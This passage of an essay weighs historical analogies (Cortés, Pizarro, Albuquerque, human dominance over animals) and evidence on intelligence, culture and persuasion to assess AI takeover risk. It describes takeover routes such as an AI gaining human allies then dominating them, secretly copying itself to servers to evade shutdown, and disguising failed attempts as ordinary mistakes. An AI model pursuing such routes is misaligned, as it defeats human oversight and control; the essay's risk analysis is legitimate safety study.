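Beating a region with ten times your power is impressive but not especially strange. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how badly mass death damages a society's ability to act together.

Kokotajlo later argued that neither figure fits the years of the conquests. He recalled that the first epidemics killed closer to half the population, and that later ones accounted for the higher totals. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans, and he predicted that it had not enabled small bands of adventurers to take over European states. This comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because no outsiders immune to the plague were trying to invade Europe.

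The total number of deaths may also be the wrong measure of the epidemic's effect. Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, whom the Aztecs elected during the revolt that drove the Spaniards out, died of smallpox before the final siege. A government can keep working through an epidemic that kills half the population, but lose its emperor at a critical moment to one that kills a few thousand people. Matthew Restall, a well-known historian of the conquests, names epidemic disease first among five factors that together explain the outcome, according to a SuperSummary study guide. He says it had immediate effects on both invasions.

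For a while, Kokotajlo's essay included the caveat that such conquests happen at least "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading more history, but the caveat was probably right. The timing he describes shows that disease can't explain how Cortés got into Tenochtitlan or found his first allies. It doesn't show that Cortés would have won the siege without disease, and in Peru the epidemic had helped to split the empire before Pizarro arrived. But Kokotajlo also argued, fairly, that civil wars and wars between great powers are common enough that an invader would not need to wait long for one.

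The critic concluded instead that researchers should study whether an AI could engineer a pandemic, a danger that doesn't depend on any similarity to Cortés.

### Who did the fighting?

Dyck calls it misleading to ask, as scholars have for five centuries, how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. The historian Stefan Rinke calls the city's fall the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war among Indigenous peoples. He now regrets using the phrase "native allies", because in many cases it was local leaders who sought the alliance.

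Historians have also rejected the story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god. In *Fifth Sun*, Camilla Townsend points out that Cortés never mentioned such a welcome in his letters at the time, though he was not a modest man. The story began to circulate decades later, according to Globeistan's *Fifth Sun by Camilla Townsend review*. Kokotajlo rejects the story too, and his argument is stronger without it. If superstition had paralysed the Aztecs, we could learn little from the conquest about how a modern government would fare against an AI. Restall describes people who responded to the invaders shrewdly and pragmatically but still lost.

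The coalition of Spaniards and local allies that attacked Tenochtitlan may have been about as large as the army defending it, so this was not simply a tiny force beating an enormous one. The researchers Kokotajlo was answering could say that the stronger side won, as usual. But the Spaniards assembled that strength within two years, from local people who had their own quarrels with the Aztecs. A takeover may well require enormous power, but the party that ends up in charge doesn't need to have that power at the start.

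It is harder to explain why the Spaniards ended up in charge. The Tlaxcalans and others joined them to achieve their own political goals, and Rinke thinks that some Nahuatl-speaking peoples were better off for a time. A thousand Spaniards among at least 80,000 armed allies look more like an auxiliary force than future rulers, yet they later broke their treaties and came to dominate everyone. Kokotajlo asks why some ambitious local ruler didn't instead play the Spaniards off against one another. He answers that superior cunning was part of the reason but that it was "mostly other things", and the only one he suggests is that the conquistadors were presumably united in the ways that mattered. In the comments he wonders whether disease let them betray their allies, but says he isn't sure.

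Time and reinforcements probably explain much of how the Spaniards became masters of their allies. According to a review in Asian Review of Books, J. C. Sharman treats the Americas as a special case in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) because of disease, and thinks that even there real control took decades if not centuries after the first victories. In Peru, Dyck explains, conquest continued long after Pizarro's death through forced resettlement, the burning of land titles and the rewriting of Inca history. Spanish settlers and officials kept arriving while epidemics kept killing the local population. The Spaniards overthrew the old rulers quickly, with a great deal of help, but they gained control over their allies slowly and needed a supply of people from Europe to do it.

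### Albuquerque's ships

Albuquerque's conquests have to be explained without disease. Lee de Jesus finds that the Portuguese had an advantage in Albuquerque's time, mainly at sea. Their ships could carry heavy guns and withstand the force of firing them, while some Asian ships had no iron nails and broke up easily under fire. With a few exceptions, notably China, Asian states had no navy, so the Portuguese were often fighting merchants. In 1509, before Albuquerque's main conquests, the Portuguese defeated an Egyptian fleet off the Indian port of Diu with guns fired from the sides of their ships.

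The Portuguese advantage shrank away from their ships. Lee de Jesus reads the defeat at Aden as a sign of how much they depended on naval power. In 1512 Albuquerque's naval guns failed against a fort near Goa, and he took it only by landing drilled infantry with pikes and firearms. In 1547 a later governor landed with about 1,800 men to face roughly 5,000 under the sultan of Gujarat. Both commanders understood that the Portuguese were strong only near their boats. The sultan's army retreated to draw them inland, but the governor saw the trap and went back to the river, where the sultan would not fight him.

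The advantage also wore off. Chinese forces captured Portuguese guns, copied them and used them to defeat a Portuguese fleet in 1522. By 1546 a Portuguese official had identified more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannons in the kingdoms around Cochin. Lee de Jesus concludes that the Portuguese may have had some superiority in the first two decades of the sixteenth century, but that no one has shown they had it in the middle of the century.

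Chroniclers' figures for these wars can also be unreliable. They wrote that about a hundred Portuguese held Cochin in 1504 against 80,000 attackers. Lee de Jesus puts the numbers at about 130 Portuguese and Cochin's small army against 5,000 attackers at most. The victory is still striking, but on this estimate the chroniclers exaggerated the number of attackers at least sixteenfold. If Spanish writers exaggerated as much, some of the ratios in Kokotajlo's essay are too high.

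Sharman argues that military superiority of any kind explains little of early European expansion. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, he credits the Europeans' ability to win local support and, above all, their deference to powerful non-Western states. For most of this period, on his account, Europeans in Asia held some coastal ports at best, often only because the local ruler tolerated them. *Beyond Guns, Germs, and Steel*, a study of Asian maritime empires, is less dismissive, concluding that European technology gave an advantage at sea, but not an insurmountable one.

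Kokotajlo acknowledges that Albuquerque wanted ports, not whole empires. He replies that Malacca was itself a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had, and that Albuquerque conquered it completely. Malacca is his best example because the defenders had guns and no epidemic helped the attackers. But it was a single city that the Portuguese could reach by sea, where they were strongest.

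None of the three cases has everything the argument needs. In Mexico and Peru, small forces brought down great empires, but they had help from disease and from equipment their opponents had never seen. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese faced healthy opponents who were familiar with guns, and they took only harbours. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque did share some methods, above all finding allies among their enemies' enemies, so Lee de Jesus goes too far in thinking that the circumstances were too different for a comparison to be of much value. But Albuquerque's success without disease doesn't show that Cortés could have succeeded without it.

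### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit the conclusion. He says the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no second Indian Ocean that the Portuguese tried and failed to conquer. He adds that he had never heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but predicted from the first two cases that a third would exist, and then found it. This supports him only slightly. A fair test would also have looked for failures, whereas he looked for another success, and there was likely to be one in an age of many expeditions.

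The Spanish and Portuguese also failed many times. Portugal failed at Aden and lost to China in 1522. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa and gained very little. Cortés joined a 1541 attempt to capture Algiers that ended in a shipwreck and an abandoned siege. The Omanis took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698, despite its European-style fortifications. The Mapuche in Chile held out against the Spanish for far longer than the Aztecs or the Incas did.

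For centuries Europeans also failed to conquer the African interior. They kept to posts at the edges of the continent and bought slaves from local chiefs, according to the New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*. The Zambezi valley was one of the few inland places where the Portuguese established themselves. Bethencourt and Curto, in *Portuguese Oceanic Expansion, 1400-1800*, explain that the Portuguese did this by working their way into the chiefdoms of a local confederation.

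Kokotajlo's critic saw Africa as evidence that disease decides the outcome of conquests, because there the Europeans lacked resistance. Kokotajlo replied that this would support him. If fever kept the Europeans out, then Africans had not defeated their technology and cunning, and the successes elsewhere look less like luck. The reply is logically sound, but it also means that whether the same people with the same skills won or lost on each continent depended on disease, which neither side controlled or understood.

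The failure most relevant to AI happened in Virginia. Paquiquineo, whom the Spanish had baptised Don Luis de Velasco, spent four years in Cuba and knew the Spaniards well by the time he returned in 1570 as the translator for a Jesuit mission. According to the New York Review of Books, the Spaniards settled peacefully near the James River. Paquiquineo waited until their boats had left and they could not get away, then led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Spaniards. Philip II cancelled further exploration of that coast.

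Failures like these don't refute Kokotajlo's claim, because he says only that such conquests are *occasionally* possible. One example is enough to refute a rule that the weaker party never wins. But to estimate how likely an AI takeover is, we need to know what proportion of attempts succeed, and we can't work that out from three successes alone.

Even a low proportion may not be very reassuring. The conquistadors were mostly private adventurers, and there were many of them, so the empires they attacked had to win every time. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

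$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent. A failed attempt warns the defenders and may discourage the attackers, as one discouraged Philip II. The danger from an AI therefore depends on whether people would notice a failed attempt and respond to it.

### From conquistadors to AI

The use of allies is the part of this history that transfers most easily to AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than humans fighting robots. The group with advisers wins, and the advisers "somehow" become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down the humans who don't. The first half of this is easy to believe. The world has plenty of rivalries, and a government or company losing to its competitors might accept help from a system it didn't fully trust, much as the Tlaxcalans did with the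 Spanish. The AI would have to be persuasive, but not so persuasive that it could talk anyone into anything.

History is least helpful in explaining the second half, turning on one's allies, because the Spaniards needed decades, epidemics and a stream of settlers to do it successfully. An AI would have no settlers, but it might have copies of itself in their place. If its human allies came to rely on it to run their army and economy, they might find it as hard to remove as the Tlaxcalans eventually found the Spanish.

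Kokotajlo also thinks an AI might not need new physical technology. Better software for flying drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and producing propaganda might be enough. The AI also wouldn't need to know much about the world at the start, if it learned quickly. Even in a world full of AI systems that people mostly control, one that was somewhat better than the rest could take over.

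Other parts of the history apply poorly to AI. The conquistadors' victims had never seen anything like them, whereas people build AI systems, test them, read what they write and argue about whether they will turn on us. Kokotajlo gives an example of how such knowledge can help. He thinks the technological gap was at least as large as the one in Mexico when American warships came to force Japan open in the 1850s. But the Japanese government had followed events abroad through Dutch and Chinese traders, and it knew the ships were coming. The man in charge stayed away from the visitors, and Japan modernised without being conquered. Kokotajlo doubts that this foreknowledge was the main reason, and suggests that Japanese unity or American restraint may have mattered more.

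His theory is that experience gave the conquistadors their edge, but no AI would have experience of taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefit. It might, but the conquests aren't evidence of that, because nobody thinks the Spaniards beat the Aztecs by being more intelligent.

The conquistadors also had a home that their enemies could not reach. No Aztec army could cross the Atlantic, so when an expedition failed, Spain could send more men and ships. An AI that people could still switch off would lack that safety, and would be more like the Portuguese on the day they went too far from the river. If it had secretly copied itself to servers in many countries, it would be more like Cortés, who could lose a battle, retreat to Tlaxcala and return the next year with a larger army.

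## What does human dominance over other animals show?

The Spaniards and the Aztecs had the same kind of mind, so the conquests can't show what happens when different kinds of mind meet. The usual evidence for that is our relationship with other animals. According to Campanella (2024), gorillas and humans had common ancestors about ten million years ago. Humans then developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, and the fate of the gorillas now depends largely on what we do.

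The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the equivalent worry about AI the "gorilla problem". The Cato Institute's review of his book *Human Compatible* quotes him asking whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence".

In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo develops this worry into what he calls the "second species" argument. He expects people to build AIs that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. He argues that these AIs will pursue large, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour and the goals sometimes grow in scope. He thinks the goals will conflict with ours by default, because what we want is complicated and our tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Humanity could then become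 only the second most powerful species on Earth and lose control of its future.

Russell writes about machines "substantially" more intelligent than people and Ngo about machines "much" more intelligent, so neither argument is about a modest advantage. But the comparison with animals also supports a lower bar for danger, because people dominate other animals without being better than them at everything. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* says that other species rely on speed, strength, camouflage and keen senses, among other things, while humans live by finding and applying information. Yet people and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, according to *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on evolution and AI.

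Humans dominate other animals without beating them at every mental task. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, an essay criticising the whole comparison, Vinding points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and can apparently beat them at some video games, including some with complex mazes. So if AIs remained bad at physical work or at some kinds of thinking, that alone would not show that they couldn't dominate us. We would need to know which ability let humans dominate, and whether AIs would have more of it than we do.

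### Cleverer animals do not usually rule

Russell and Ngo both say that the ability is intelligence. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this conclusion rests on a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, and leopards quite often kill them. Its author, who admits to being no expert, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it or wipes out the less clever animals that threaten it. Grace makes the same point with elephants, which have not in any sense beaten gnats.

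The author thinks humans dominate other animals because some qualitative difference separates us from all of them, and the species on the cleverer side of that divide wins. Another such divide might separate us from future AIs, but the author sees no reason to be, say, 90% confident that it will.

This is a good objection to any argument that infers dominance directly from greater intelligence. It is harder to answer for a modest advantage than for superintelligence, because chimpanzees are smarter than leopards but seem to gain very little from it. If modestly smarter AIs are dangerous, it must be because they have more of whatever allowed humans to dominate other animals.

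### Individual brains and cumulative culture

One possible explanation for human dominance is *cumulative culture*, the knowledge, tools and institutions that people pass on and add to over generations. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Henrich (2016) argues that cumulative culture explains human success, rather than individual intelligence. Other animals have little of it. In *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success*, an interview in Maclean's, he guesses that a chimpanzee learns perhaps 5% of what it knows from other chimpanzees and works out the rest for itself.

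Part of his evidence comes from *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (2007), by Esther Herrmann and colleagues. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 toddlers, according to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about the physical world, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on problems about the social world. This fits the idea that humans inherit mainly a talent for learning from one another.

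The tests may not be sensitive enough to prove this. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes. Either apes are hardly cleverer than monkeys or the tests miss much of the difference, in which case they could also miss a difference between apes and children. The children were also only about two and a half, while some of the apes were adults. Henrich says that humans get much smarter between the ages of 2.5 and 25 and that apes don't. He credits culture, but a child's brain is still growing at two and a half, so biology probably explains some of the improvement.

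His other evidence is about adults. In 1860 Robert Burke set out from Cooper's Creek in central Australia with three companions, five loaded camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food, aiming to reach the north coast and return. Henrich and McElreath recount in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that the men reached the coast after eight weeks but ran short of supplies on the way back and began eating their pack animals. One man died. The other three got back to Cooper's Creek but couldn't hunt or fish well enough to feed themselves there.

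Aboriginal people gave the explorers fish, and the explorers also watched them make bread from nardoo, a water fern. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local people made the plant safe to eat by grinding it, rinsing it with water and heating it, but the explorers didn't know the whole procedure. Burke and his deputy, William Wills, died. Kay (2018), in a review of *The Secret of Our Success*, explains that the third man, John King, survived only because he made contact with local people. Henrich remarks that any local adolescent could have done what these men could not.

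Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition is a larger example. According to Boyd, in *Culture*, ice trapped the expedition for two winters and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. *The Secret of Our Success*, a magazine article on Henrich's work (Holmes, 2016), adds that the men were mostly young and healthy and that the Inuit name for a nearby bay means "lots of fat".

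These stories are not controlled experiments. People retell the expeditions that go wrong, and 129 men in one place need far more food than a small band of Inuit. But Franklin's men were presumably about as intelligent as the Inuit, and even with years to work out how to live there, their intelligence did not make up for the knowledge they lacked.

Producing that knowledge didn't require geniuses. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a paper on how culture shaped human lives, argues that a population of fairly unintelligent inventors can produce things no single genius could, by keeping the best ideas of each generation. Cleverness can even lead people to abandon useful practices. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by long soaking and toasting. A small amount of cyanide left in the root has no taste but does serious harm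 over many years, so a cook who sensibly dropped a step that seemed pointless would slowly poison the family.

If Henrich is right, the number of people who share knowledge should matter as well as how clever they are. He cites Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the rest of Australia. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there and their toolkit had only about 24 items. Over thousands of years they had lost, or never developed, fishing spears, boomerangs and cold-weather clothing, while people across the strait had almost all the Tasmanian tools and hundreds more.

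Archaeologists can't easily tell why a tool disappeared, so Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants tried to copy a picture using complicated image-editing software. Each then left the result, and up to two pages of advice, for the next "generation". Some participants could learn from one predecessor and others from five. By the tenth generation, everyone who had five predecessors was more skilled than everyone who had one.

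To show what this means for AI, Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from intelligence, but mostly that of Alice and the generations between them. He also benefits from banks, messaging and other ways of coordinating with strangers.

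So an AI that only matched one human brain, with no access to human culture, would get "nearly nothing" from its intelligence. An AI twice as smart as any person, living in our society, could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, but its technology wouldn't be twice as good. Grace allows for exceptions in fields where the single best mind sets the limit. If no person can solve a mathematical problem, an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass all of humanity by solving it.

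### A step that happens only once?

Vinding accepts this account of human success and concludes that AIs could not do to us what we did to chimpanzees. He identifies two steps that separate modern humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language, which lets us build up sciences, and technology that each generation improves. He calls both "zero-to-one" changes. Chimpanzees have no physics, while ours predicts the movements of the planets very accurately. An AI could improve those predictions slightly, but it could not repeat the change from having no physics to having some.

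He also denies that AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't grasp what a parliament or a laboratory is, but we have general theories of computation, economics and conflict that would also apply to an AI.

Vinding is probably right that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to the gap between AIs and humans, but a much smaller gap could still be dangerous. The Spaniards conquered the Aztec empire even though both societies had language, cities and cumulative technology, so the difference between them was one of degree. Differences that Vinding calls merely quantitative, such as harvesting more energy or storing more knowledge, have often decided which human societies ruled over others.

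Speed is another difference of degree that might matter a great deal. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days. A world full of AIs that worked thirty times faster than people would feel roughly like that to us, even if the AIs were no cleverer.

Vinding says his essay is not an argument for complacency. He wants people to worry less about one machine that suddenly surpasses everyone, and more about cultural and institutional change. His argument weakens the case for a sudden takeover by a lone superintelligence, but it does much less to rule out danger from many AIs with modest advantages.

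### What AIs inherit from us

AIs learn from our books instead of starting in the Stone Age, so Grace's Alice is not a reassuring model for them. Because developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, a human-level AI would be more like Bob than Alice, but with a very large library's worth of knowledge. AI's dependence on human culture is also good evidence for Henrich's view. Another commenter on the LessWrong post observes that someone with today's training methods and computing power in 1950 might not have got much out of them, because there was no internet to train on.

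AIs might also be better than we are at passing on what they learn. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, and much of what the expert knows dies with them. A developer can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, in minutes. Participants in the laboratory experiment did much better with five predecessors to learn from than with one. An AI could in principle draw on the work of thousands of others, as OpenAI's agents began to do on their message board.

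There is no particular reason to think humans are close to the limit of what cumulative culture allows. *Limits to Learning*, another LessWrong essay, says that humans took off, rather than other clever animals, because we were first. The first species to cross a threshold has probably only just crossed it, so our way of sharing knowledge, by talking and writing, may be about the worst that could still produce a civilisation.

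Grace's best guess is that AIs will easily outdo people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile of knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If she is right, AIs may be in an even stronger position than a comparison of individual brains suggests, and her objection changes the argument for danger without defeating it. People gained power over animals mostly through their ability to learn from one another, and this may be where AIs have their largest advantage. The whole population of AIs would share that advantage, so the culture argument fits well with Karnofsky's argument from numbers.

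### Knowledge that AIs may not get

Some of what a society knows is not in its books. Grace points out that people also learn by copying habits and working alongside others, and that they inherit objects with knowledge built into them. The owner of a factory benefits from the thinking of everyone who designed it, even if nobody wrote that thinking down. The manioc growers show that a society can depend on a procedure that none of its members could explain. Grace expects AIs to be able to learn such things too, if people give them the same opportunities to watch, ask and practise that other people have.

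AIs would also have to discover things that nobody knows yet. *Limits to Learning* argues that new knowledge comes from slow trial and error in the real world, however intelligent the learner is. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but only because it could play against itself as many times as needed. No simulator lets an AI practice taking over the world in this way. It would have to learn from real attempts, and the early ones would fail where people could see them.

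The essay is persuasive about grand plans that nobody has tried before, such as building a new weapon in secret, but less so about plans made of familiar parts. An AI could get plenty of practice at hacking, trading and persuasion through the jobs people give it, and most of its failures there would look like ordinary mistakes.

The other limit is access to what society offers. Bob can order his drinks only because shops will sell to him. Grace notes that the power people get from their society varies enormously with whether they have a job, a vote or a public office, and that humans may choose not to grant AIs such things. An AI might know everything in the library and still be unable to sign a contract or hold property.

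Neither explorer could have managed if his hosts had turned him away. King lived because local people helped him. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) describes how the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two years among the Inuit during a survey of the Arctic, and credited what he learned from them when he reached the South Pole safely in 1911.

People can choose what access to give AIs, while gorillas never had that kind of choice about us. But AIs without access to email, money or software aren't much use, so their owners have good reasons to grant that access. People could also keep AIs from pooling what they learn, but that would make the AIs less productive.

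### Mammoths, moa and simple tools

If human power came from accumulated knowledge, we might expect people to have been fairly harmless until they had much of it. A comment on the LessWrong post quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies giving people much power began to build up only a few thousand years ago.

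The disappearance of the world's large animals suggests that this date is too late. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, most of the largest land animals outside Africa died out. Australia lost its giant marsupials, and the Americas lost their mammoths and ground sloths. In both places this happened after people arrived, though researchers disagree about how soon after. The hunters had spears and fire, and they could teach their children to use both.

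They would not have needed to kill every animal they saw, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose that births add 2% a year to a population of a million animals, after natural deaths, and that hunters kill 3% a year. The population then shrinks by 1% a year, and after a thousand years the number left is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 43$$

These numbers are invented, and real hunters might give up on an animal as it became rare. But they might also live mostly on smaller prey and kill a large animal whenever they met one. In this example, the population falls by about a fifth in each 25-year human generation. The hunters could have wiped out the species without wanting to, and perhaps without knowing that it was declining.

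Researchers have long disputed whether hunting was the main cause. The American extinctions came near the end of the last ice age, when the climate was warming and the vegetation was changing, and for many of the lost species archaeologists have found little or no direct evidence of hunting. But many of these animals had survived earlier warm periods, when there were no people in the Americas. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside human hunters from the beginning, lost far fewer of them. Many researchers think that hunting and climate both contributed.

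New Zealand is a clearer case. Polynesian settlers, probably only a few thousand of them, arrived around the thirteenth century and found several species of moa, flightless birds of which the largest weighed over 200 kilograms. The settlers hunted the moa for food, took their eggs and burned the forests where they lived. Within about two centuries the moa were extinct, though the climate had changed little compared with the end of the ice age.

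So people with even a small stock of shared knowledge can destroy species that have none, without planning to. This supports the view that a modest advantage could make AIs dangerous, and it suggests that they could do great harm as a side effect of pursuing something else. But people, unlike moa, keep records and can notice a decline while there is still time to act, although they have not always acted on what they noticed.

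## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Cumulative culture helps explain why people as a group dominate other animals, but not who holds power within a society. If that depended mainly on intelligence, the cleverest people would be in charge, and Grace finds little sign that they are. Mensa, the society for people with very high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Elected politicians seem only slightly cleverer than average. People with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

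Other advantages can easily match that. At a return of 5% a year, someone of average intelligence who inherited between $120,000 and $370,000 would have the same extra income. Grace also lists social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. AIs might have none of these, and no legal rights. She imagines a world full of scheming AIs in that position, who are so persuasive that people are constantly at risk of handing them power. People hold back mainly because everyone knows what the AIs would do with it.

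The usual argument for AI risk assumes that a lead in intelligence eventually outweighs any deficit in other resources, but Grace knows of no reason to believe this. One might equally expect whoever has the most control now to gain more, which would favour people, since they start with nearly all of it.

One objection is that people are too similar in ability for us to learn much from their incomes. Grace replies that the human range is often wide. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and computers took from the 1950s to 1997 to get from amateur level to world champion. That is a fair answer for chess, but income is a poor measure of power because it leaves out what people achieve without being paid, and many clever people don't want power. People with an IQ of 130 or more are also fairly common, at about one in 44, whereas an AI with a modest advantage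 would be better than *anyone* at some important tasks.

Grace's example of intelligence at the very top of the human range is John von Neumann, one of the hundred thousand people who worked on the Manhattan Project. His joining didn't make the work quick. She thinks a few individuals may have kept it from taking twice as long, and that these were more likely managers than scientists. So, she argues, anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo such a project is wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand". This is a strong argument against one AI inventing a superweapon by itself, but a much weaker one against a hundred thousand AIs doing so.

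### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general version of the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Their case depends on distinguishing capability (how well a system performs tasks) from power (how much it can change in the world). In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

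Developers of self-driving cars used a loop much like AlphaGo Zero's practice against itself, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. The process took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous, so developers could expand testing only a little each round. Institutions can be slower still. Air traffic control runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

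Some of these limits would restrain a hostile AI less than an honest one. A hospital's approval process slows down a company that wants to sell it diagnostic software, but not an attacker who wants to shut down its computers. Other limits, such as the need for money, hardware and access, would restrain both. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI's power are "(and should be)" external, so they are partly recommending that people keep such limits in place. The existence of these limits today doesn't guarantee that people will keep them.

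### How much room is there above human level?

*Headroom* is how much better than people it is possible to be at a task. Noughts and crosses has none, because two competent players always draw and a superintelligence could do no better. Grace adds that a task can have little headroom because people already get most of the value from it. Forks, for example, are already about 95% as good as they can be, so a machine might design them faster than we do but could not make them much better.

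Weather forecasting has limited headroom for a different reason. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose that errors double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times more precise would then extend the forecast by

$$2 \times \log_2(1{,}000) \approx 20 \text{ days}$$

The actual gain would be smaller, because the smallest errors grow fastest. A forecaster who was more intelligent but had the same measurements as everyone else would gain even less.

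Grace expects much more headroom in contests, because however good both players become, the better one still wins. She also expects it in tasks where speed matters and thinking is the slow part, and in tasks where people use clumsy methods. Calculators were bound to beat us at arithmetic, for example, because we can hold only a few digits in our heads. But opponents in a contest can improve too. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" meeting equally good virtual defence attorneys, which would leave the courts much as they were.

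In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share a title with the essay, Narayanan claims that "most tasks aren't like chess". Lack of computing power limits people at chess, but writing has different limits, and medical research is held up by missing knowledge that someone has to go out and collect. He and Kapoor proposed two tests of this idea. They predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

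The blogger Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where people didn't need to be good at forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think we are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim wasn't about biology. They argued that people forecast well because of training, data and tools, and that a team with all three can already forecast almost as accurately as is possible.

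### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

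The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose their proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Others came from the top tenth of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, or from a British fundraising firm.

| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
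|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the debaters' results were compared with its score in each experiment separately. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average.

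The AI's lead came from speed and volume. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

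In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the fundraising firm had worked for. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also couldn't detect a lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the humans. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes on such a conversation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect.

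This study doesn't strictly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interest, and giving away part of a £1 bonus hardly is. But they chose persuasion as a task where human limitations matter little, and in this study, limits on how fast people can think and type explained the AI's entire lead over the best debaters. People are more careful with their savings than with their opinions, but I don't expect that limitation to disappear when the stakes are higher.

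### Forecasting

The evidence on forecasting is closer to what they predicted. The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, are far better than ordinary ones. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters. Epoch AI explains that its questions come from prediction markets and from databases, and concern events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. One way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score:

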